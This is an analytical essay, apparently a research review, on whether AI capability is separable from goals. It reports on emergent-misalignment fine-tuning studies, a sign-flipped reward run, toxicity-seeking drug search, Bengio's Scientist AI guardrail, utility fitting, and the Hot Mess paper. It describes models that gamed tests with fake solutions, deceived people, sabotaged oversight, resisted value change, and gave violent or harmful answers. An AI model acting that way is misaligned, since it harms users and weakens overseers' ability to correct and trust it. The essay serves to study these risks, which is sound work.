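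Their 2026 reply is that the agency would be in the surrounding code, where people can see it, rather than hidden inside the model. This is a real advantage, because someone who wants to change the goal can edit the code, and an honest predictor has no goal of its own to protect. If asked, it will also report whether a plan is likely to involve disabling the off switch. But instrumental convergence applies to the loop as much as to any other agent, so the loop's safety depends heavily on the guardrail.

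The guardrail assesses each decision separately, so it can allow many decisions that are acceptable individually but too risky together. Suppose the odds of some disaster start at one in a million, and each decision raises them by 1% of their current value, a small enough increase for the guardrail to allow. After 1,000 decisions, the odds are about 21,000 times as high, and the chance of disaster is about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. They leave the safety of agents built this way to future work.

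### Deciding what to investigate

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superb predictor would have to plan its own research also applies to the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions are enough to design experiments. In the drug example, a second trial is worth running because the chance of finding a benefit is 90% under one explanation and 20% under the other. If it were 60% under both, the result would not help us decide which was true. The system can compare experiments in this way and leave people to decide whether to run them.

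The software around the predictor could also search databases or run programs while answering a question, but only to make that answer more accurate. If some part of the system learns to choose these steps, Bengio and colleagues want it judged by the same training objective, not by what happens in the world afterwards.

The restriction might make the system a worse researcher. It could use the result of one experiment when suggesting the next, but developers couldn't train it on how well its suggestions worked out, because that would bring back the pressure to steer. A rival system that learned from years of its own successes and failures might develop better judgement about which experiments to try.

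### If competitors build agents anyway

Most leading AI companies are still pursuing agents, which Bengio attributes to the prospect of quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Bengio and colleagues argue that only worldwide coordination can end such a race, and that countries may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits more safely. Getting those benefits without agents is plausible in medical research, where people often want an explanation, but less so for a company that wants its customers' refunds processed, because a forecast can't do that.

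The guardrail is a better answer to competition, because it would be useful even if everyone else built agents. But it would be expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that donors, governments or AI companies would have to pay for training on the scale of the most advanced systems. LawZero started with $30 million. Its developers also can't save money by starting from an existing language model, except in experiments, because the 2026 design requires them to train the predictor only on text converted into records of who said what. Consequence invariance would also forbid them from trying several versions on customers and keeping the one that gets the best results, as software companies commonly do.

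## Experiments that changed what a trained system pursued

Nobody has finished building Bengio's predictor, so the case for it is still theoretical. But people have changed what working AI systems pursue, sometimes by accident, and we can look at how much of its ability each system kept.

### Two reversed rewards

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write what people liked least. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) explains how it happened. The researchers wanted GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early models, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Raters chose the best continuation from each set of four. A second model learned from 5,000 of these choices to predict how much raters would like a continuation, and its prediction became the reward. When the training worked properly, raters preferred the trained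 model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

A model that maximises such a reward and nothing else tends to write incoherent text that happens to score well, so Ziegler and colleagues included a penalty for straying from natural text:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here r is the predicted rating of a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model would write it, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a continuation that has become much more probable than it was under the original model.

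Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have turned the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus, and the model would have written nonsense. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and it worked as before. The model therefore learned to write text that would get the worst ratings while staying close to natural language.

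The table uses invented numbers and β = 1 to show why this preserved fluency. In the ideal case, training multiplies each continuation's original probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, or by e<sup>−r/β</sup> if the reward is reversed, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Continuation | Predicted rating | Original probability | After normal training | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
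| Plain | 0 | 79% | 35% | 16% |
| Cheerful | +2 | 20% | 65% | 0.6% |
| Offensive | −6 | 1% | 0.001% | 83% |
| Gibberish | −6 | one in a trillion | practically 0 | less than one in 10 billion |

In this example, raters dislike gibberish as much as offensive text, so the reversed reward multiplies the probability of each by about 400 before rescaling. Offensive text was uncommon to begin with, but gibberish was far rarer, so offensive text now dominates and gibberish is still rare.

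The researchers had instructed raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. But the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished.

Urbina and colleagues made a similar change on purpose in a 2022 study. Their company's software searched for promising new drugs and penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic, but for the study they rewarded toxicity instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. Urbina said the process was no different from their usual work. He and his colleagues concluded that they had turned a thought experiment about misuse into a computational proof, although making a weapon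 from a predicted molecule would take much more work.

This closely resembles Kant's comparison of the physician and the poisoner. The software had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, and the same ability then helped to find them. Both cases support the view that intelligence is separable from particular ends. But they are easy cases, because people had written the goal down as a separate number, like the destination in Russell's self-driving car. It would be more surprising if training could redirect a system's ends when nobody had written the new ends down.

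### Insecure code and harmful answers

In a study reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, which the original model never did. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

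Two controls help identify the cause. The effect didn't appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class. So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to make a model malicious. It seems to matter that the model is giving flawed code to somebody who wanted good code.

The 20% figure probably overstates how often such a model misbehaves. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance, which is still much higher than one would expect from training a model on programming.

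Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of good advice did not. For example, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

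Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model no bad answers to imitate and only scored its own answers higher when they were wrong. In many subjects, it still became misaligned. The researchers suggest that so little information was enough because the model already had some representation of general bad behaviour that training could draw on.

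The training data doesn't have to be harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a similar effect.

### Turning a persona up and down

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns called features. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning on bad data, then added each one to the original model's activity to see its effect.

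Ten features had especially strong effects. Wang and colleagues called the strongest the "toxic persona", because in ordinary text it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models removed much of their misbehaviour. Several of the others involved sarcasm, including one that is active in long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

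Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. In their view, fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad code more likely, and the model then behaves maliciously in other ways too. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned versions of o3-mini.

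A rough calculation shows how this could explain the security-class control. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 that a model acts as a helpful assistant rather than a malicious character. If nobody asks for a security flaw, the malicious character includes one 80% of the time and the assistant 2% of the time. Each flawed example therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 40, and after two examples it is more likely than the assistant. But if a teacher asks for a flaw to show a class, both characters would provide one, so the example doesn't change the odds. Real training makes much smaller adjustments and needs far more examples, but the same logic may apply.

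Other researchers have found related patterns by different methods. Chen and colleagues compared a model's activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. Soligo and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from models trained on different bad datasets and found that the directions were very similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

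Li and colleagues dispute that these directions are general. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, at −0.04. Li and colleagues then tried removing each direction from a version of Olmo that had learned to give bad medical advice.

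| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

Removing the wrong one of the two directions more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. If both kinds of training had simply strengthened the same evil character, removing either direction should have lowered that rate.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect is strongest on questions similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each question was from the training data in the original model's internal activity, and how evil the fine-tuned model's answer was. The correlation between the two averaged −0.73. When they instead told a model to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't make a model switch entirely to an evil persona.

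That conclusion seems right, but it is compatible with a weaker persona account, in which a model adopts the character more readily in situations that resemble its training. The average also makes the comparison with instructed evil look clearer than it is. In Olmo, telling the model to be evil produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Learning the skill without the malice

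Emergent misalignment is less common than the first studies implied. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and judged over a million answers. Because even training on secure code made some models' answers slightly worse, they counted only the difference between the insecure and secure versions. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it both times: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large. Three others showed it once.

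The effect was striking when it occurred. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" to complete. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with ending the friendship, and the insecure version with threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, but the correlation of 0.67 is based on only 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest. If the pattern holds generally, the effect matters more for future systems than for today's small ones. Small models can also show it. Wang and colleagues mention a study that used different training data and produced misaligned answers 40% of the time in a much smaller model.

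Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have prevented it while preserving at least 90% of the skill.

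Misalignment was much harder to avoid when models were trained to give reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, usually early in training, and none could learn 90% of the task without doing so. This is partly because the test included questions about human safety, which a model with that training will naturally do badly on. But most models could still learn the task without becoming generally untruthful.

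These results count against the claim that ability and goals vary independently in AI systems as people build them. The developers were training a narrow skill, but the model's behaviour also changed in areas nobody had targeted. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have found it easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to confine the bad behaviour to one task. This fits Taylor's view that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others.

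But the link between ability and goals is weaker than it first appears, because the control with the security class shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. A readiness to harm the user, rather than the programming skill itself, apparently spread to other questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that bad goals come together than that ability and goals do. The secure-code results are more direct evidence of a link with ability, because harmless programming practice also slightly affected how some models behaved.

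A developer might not be able to use this distinction in practice. They may fine-tune a model on thousands of programming examples and not know that many contain security flaws. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when three-quarters of the code examples were insecure, or when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad. Training on the flawed code would make the model more useful for programming but also slightly more malicious, and tests of programming alone wouldn't reveal the second change.

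### How much ability survived

A small amount of further training reversed misalignment in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues took a version of the model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning on good health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

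A hundred or so examples can't teach a model how to answer questions about money, medicine and friendship, so the ability to give good answers must have survived the first round of training. This supports the view that intelligence is separable from particular ends, because the model used much the same ability to give helpful answers, then harmful ones, then helpful ones again.

There are two reasons to be cautious about how easy the reversal was. First, the model trained on good health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated training may have suppressed the misbehaviour without removing its cause. Second, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost immediately, but mainly because the good and bad answers in the training data differed in length. Once the lengths matched,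 the researchers could repeatedly misalign the model and realign it. Wang and colleagues' result may not have the same flaw, but it is worth checking.

Some repairs may also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study in which three common repair methods reduced misalignment overall, but some of it still appeared in response to particular cues, including harmless ones.

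It's less clear how much general ability the misaligned models kept. Researchers usually check that the models' answers are coherent, and many are. The small model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time was coherent 99% of the time. But under Li and colleagues' instructions for judging coherence, a completely incorrect answer can still get full marks if it makes sense in context, so a model could pass while becoming much worse at mathematics.

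Tests of honesty don't settle the question either. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4o did about 20 percentage points worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. A model that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis might have forgotten the truth, or might know it and say something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that common tests of emergent misalignment can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour, and that the measured rate also depends on the questions and who judges the answers. A better test of what models still know would be to give them the same mathematics and science exams before and after fine-tuning, with a reward for correct answers.

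The evidence shows that fluency, relevance and a good deal of knowledge can survive a change of goals. Ability may not survive completely intact, but the tool view doesn't require that. If a surgeon turned to crime and got slightly worse at surgery, we would still say that the same skill had served two purposes.

### A new goal or a new character?

Fine-tuning may have changed only which character the models imitate, whereas we have so far assumed that it changed their ends. An actor who plays Iago after playing Desdemona doesn't acquire a desire to ruin Othello. Similarly, a language model that outputs the claim that AI should enslave humans may be continuing the text as a character with that view would, which is roughly what Drexler means by mimicry.

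The persona features fit this reading well, and so do the villain's comic style and the references to a "bad boy persona". The models' inconsistency is further evidence. Li and colleagues added one or a few random pieces of text to the end of a question, leaving its meaning almost unchanged, and rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. A model's average rating for the same question typically varied by more than 50 points depending on which text they had added. It's hard to see why random text would make so much difference if the model had a stable goal of harming people.

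In most of these experiments, researchers also ask the model one question and judge its answer. They don't place obstacles in its way, so the experiments can't show whether it steers towards an outcome. A model that recommends robbing a bank hasn't planned a robbery, and it may give harmless advice in the next conversation.

There is some evidence that training can change what models do as well as what they say. Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the usual questions, but they were more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. This behavior is closer to pursuing an end than talk alone is, though a habit of cheating could also explain it, as it could explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fake solutions to programming tests.

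If we accept the deflationary reading, we should apply it to well-behaved models too, because the helpful assistant is also a character that developers trained the model to play. If the misaligned version has no goal of harming us, we can't assume that the original had a goal of helping us. The experiments would then show that the same ability can serve very different characters, but not that a model's own goals are separable from its ability, since they may not have changed any goals of its own. This is still good evidence for the tool view's claim about particular ends, but it leaves open the possibility that the underlying system has no ends at all.

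The deflationary reading is less reassuring about safety, because a model that only imitates a blackmailer can still send a blackmail email. Still, the random additions and the quick reversal are what we would expect from Drexler's account of mimicry, and they suggest that emergent misalignment is usually more like a character the model plays than a lasting goal. But researchers found both in models that were answering questions, and a model that spends months on one project might keep the same character throughout.

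## Measurements of whether more capable models pursue goals more consistently

If training for hard tasks produces goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then more capable models should pursue their aims more consistently than weaker ones. The fine-tuning experiments can't settle this because most compare a model with an altered version of itself. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence, though their results seem to conflict at first. As models improve, their stated preferences become more orderly, the effort they put into a task shows no clear trend, and their mistakes on the hardest questions may become less consistent.

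### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from trivial ones, such as receiving a kayak, to momentous ones, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Then they looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices.

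Because models don't always give the same answer, the method treats each outcome's value as varying around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, and σ is how much that value varies. Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

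Three outcomes show how the fitting works. Suppose the denominator is 1 for every pair, and a model chooses a horse over a kayak 14 times out of 20, or 70% of the time. The horse is then worth about 0.52 more to it than the kayak. If it chooses $500,000 over the horse 17 times out of 20, the money is worth about 1.04 more than the horse. If we set the kayak at 0, the horse is at 0.52 and the money at 1.56. These numbers predict that the model will choose the money over the kayak about 94% of the time. If it does so 19 times out of 20, a single scale describes all its choices. If it instead chooses the kayak 14 times out of 20, its preferences go in a circle and no three numbers can reproduce them.

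With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, focusing on pairs where the fitted values were close or there was little data. They then tested the fitted values on other choices.

The fit improved steadily with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that they used to measure general ability. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether a model's preferences among them formed a circle. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. It would therefore be hard to run a money pump on them, at least with these outcomes.

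More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. They valued some situations according to where those situations were likely to lead, as an agent with instrumental goals would. The match between a situation's value and the value of its likely results was much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, for example that working hard makes a promotion less likely.

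The fitted values included some that no developer is likely to have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues compared how GPT-4o valued different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures when the original preference was strong. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their current goals, although the researchers say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist being changed.

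### Whose preferences are they?

These results are what we would expect if capable models were developing goals, but they come from what models say. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted values also predict freer answers by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their own highest-valued option a little over 60% of the time. The fitted values are therefore related to the models' open answers, but those answers are still weak evidence of how the models would act.

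The answers also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the model expresses indifference in a forced choice. As evidence, they note that GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised it to $10,000, and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts always picking the first option as a 50–50 preference, and this made the fitted values better at predicting other choices.

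Their interpretation is plausible for the car, but averaging also removes information that matters for predicting behaviour. An agent acting in the world sees the options in only one order. If it takes the first of two roughly equal offers, we can't predict that choice from its averaged preferences, which show only that it is indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and putting the questions after long passages about programming. The fitted values stayed much the same. But they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none of the changes altered the meaning of the question. Li and colleagues found that their models were very sensitive to random additions, but those models had been deliberately made to misbehave and gave longer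 answers, so both findings may be right.

A more basic problem is that a model can produce an orderly ranking that isn't its own. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to answer as various American politicians. The values it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The close match between two similar politicians suggests these rankings weren't haphazard. So the ranking a model gives without such an instruction may belong to the helpful assistant it has learned to play.

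The values of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable, even when the models came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, Heylighen's view that language models get their values from human writing fits the finding at least as well as the idea that each model develops goals by learning to do hard tasks.

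The fitted values are also fairly easy to change. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played the citizens. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. After fine-tuning, it named its own highest-valued option 30% of the time, down from 37%. It therefore kept most of its tendency to choose what it ranked highest, even though the ranking had changed. This supports the tool view's claim that intelligence can be separated from particular ends.

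### How much of its ability a model uses

A model might have orderly preferences and still make little effort to achieve anything. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort on goals that the researchers supplied. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares the model's average result with two others:

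$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R<sub>random</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and R<sub>full</sub> is the result we would expect if the model fully used its abilities. Suppose a model's skills at the separate parts of a task predict a score of 80, random actions score 20, and the model scores 62. Its goal-directedness is (62 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.70. A weaker model that scores 50, exactly what its skills predict, gets 1.00 because it fully used its abilities, even though it did worse at the task.

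The tasks involved stacking up to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. If one block is 10 cm high and another is 9.5 cm, a model that measures each once has a 36% chance of ranking them wrongly. If it measures each ten times and takes the averages, the chance falls to 13%. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated how well it would do at the whole task with that accuracy.

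In another task, the researchers told the model the heights of the blocks and asked it to divide them into two towers as equal as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, it had to do all this and measure the blocks itself.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

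The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a further test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. So the score seems to measure something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks with blocks. But the score wasn't strongly related to ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo built towers almost perfectly when they were given the design, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the design.

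This is weak evidence against the prediction that goal-directedness grows with capability, because the researchers tested only eight models in one simple environment. They also tried to include models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because those models often made up the environment's responses. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that stacking five blocks is much too easy to require the kind of persistence they have in mind.

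A low score doesn't necessarily show a lack of goals, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A model that stops after one measurement might therefore be pursuing brevity rather than making little effort. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of the results predicted from its skills.

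### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system with the wrong goal to go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence". If total error is 0.25 and variance is 0.16, the error-incoherence is 64%.

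The table applies the formula used for programming to three imaginary models. Each model passes an average of 75% of four software tests, so each has an error of 0.25.

| Pass rates on the four tests | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 100%, 80%, 60%, 60% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

The model in the top row fails the same test every time. If the model in the middle row retries the test from a randomly chosen failure, it has a 64% chance of passing. So in programming, error-incoherence measures how often trying again would fix a mistake.

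Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming, and attitudes to things like being switched off. The next table summarises how error-incoherence changed.

| Condition | Change in error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Higher in every kind of task |
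| Larger model, easy questions | Lower |
| Larger model, hardest questions | About the same or higher, with noisy results |
| More reasoning through the developer's settings | Slightly lower, except in Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several attempts | Lower |

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning came with higher error-incoherence. To check this, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as the short ones.

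The results for model size come mainly from Qwen3 models answering MMLU questions. Larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, however, consistent errors fell faster with size than scattered ones, so scattered errors made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

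In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in getting there. The researchers take this to suggest that a model may learn the right objective before it becomes good at pursuing it. But every training example led to the same lowest point, so no other goal fitted the data, unlike in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the barn painter.

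Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### Does scatter show a lack of goals?

Critics soon objected that the measurements don't support this conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, points out that error-incoherence measures the make-up of a model's errors, not their size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0%, which counts as perfectly coherent.

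A stronger model could have twice the error-incoherence of a weaker one and still give more accurate, less scattered answers.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Stronger model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |

This also explains how error-incoherence can rise while models get better at long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied to RobertM that companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but do little to influence which kind remains. He still found scattered errors reassuring, because if a model pursues a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal is less likely to stay the same across copies or over time.

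His reply is reasonable if the wrong goal shows up as errors on the test. But a model with an unwanted goal that answers exam questions correctly makes no errors to divide into bias and variance. RobertM complained that the paper assumes models don't hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a model hiding its aims would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, and so would show up as bias. It would do so only if the researchers test it in a situation where its aim makes a difference and they know the right outcome.

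A model can also have a clear goal and fail to carry it out. Averaging four independent attempts cuts variance to a quarter. In the example with an error of 0.25, this would reduce variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and leave squared bias at 0.09. Error-incoherence would fall from 64% to 31%, even though the model's aims had not changed.

*The Hot Mess of AI* makes an exception for badly chosen training targets. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had well-chosen targets, but they expect consistent errors to dominate as models trained towards badly chosen ones become more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fake solutions to programming tests are an example of this problem. So the paper gives little reassurance about goals that developers reward by mistake.

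*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about long reasoning. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two answers, while a longer argument can make several look right. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

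The word "coherence" also caused confusion, as one author agreed in the comments on RobertM's post. That author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. The researchers have since revised both the paper and their summary of it.

The same confusion affects a small survey that the paper uses as further evidence. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that people call a thermostat more coherent than Google because it has one simple goal. But an agent can have many complicated goals without undermining its own efforts, and a company or machine with such goals could endanger other agents.

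### Why the results need not conflict

An accountant might rank her favourite holidays without contradicting herself. She might also check every receipt when that is her only job for the day but skip some during a bigger audit, and make different mistakes in her sums each time. These behaviours are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues measured something like the consistency of her ranking, Everitt and colleagues something like her tendency to skip receipts during the bigger audit, and Hägele and colleagues something like how much her mistakes vary.

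Hägele and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, asked repeatedly about being disconnected, switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable. A fitted utility function can account for the switching by giving the two answers nearly equal values, but the fit is then no longer evidence that the model has a strong preference about being disconnected. A model can therefore have orderly preferences overall but almost no preference on the question that matters most for safety.

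The newest models in these studies date from the spring of 2025, and the trends may not continue in the far more capable models that companies have released since. None of the studies followed a model through weeks of work on one project, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals to matter most.

### Finding a stored goal and changing it

Behaviour alone may never settle whether a system has a goal, because good habits can produce the same behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict how much a model valued an outcome from its internal activity while it read the description. The probe worked better on larger models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to an agent working on tasks. The researchers found that difficulty and irrelevant cues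 that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, but changes that left a task equally difficult did not. They then used probes to test for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

A successful probe shows that a system contains the information, but not that the system uses it. A hotel guest could work out the thermostat's setting from a thermometer on the wall, but changing the number on the thermometer wouldn't change the room's temperature, whereas turning the thermostat's dial would. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on this kind of intervention to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

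For example, suppose an agent in a maze is heading for a red door. Researchers find the internal pattern that seems to represent its destination and replace it with the pattern for a blue door. The pattern is probably a stored goal if the agent turns round, finds a way past a wall placed in front of the blue door, and heads back there after an interruption. If it takes one step towards the blue door and then wanders off, the pattern probably affects only its next move. Wang and colleagues made a similar intervention when they strengthened and weakened the "toxic persona", but they judged single answers, so they couldn't see whether the effect persisted.

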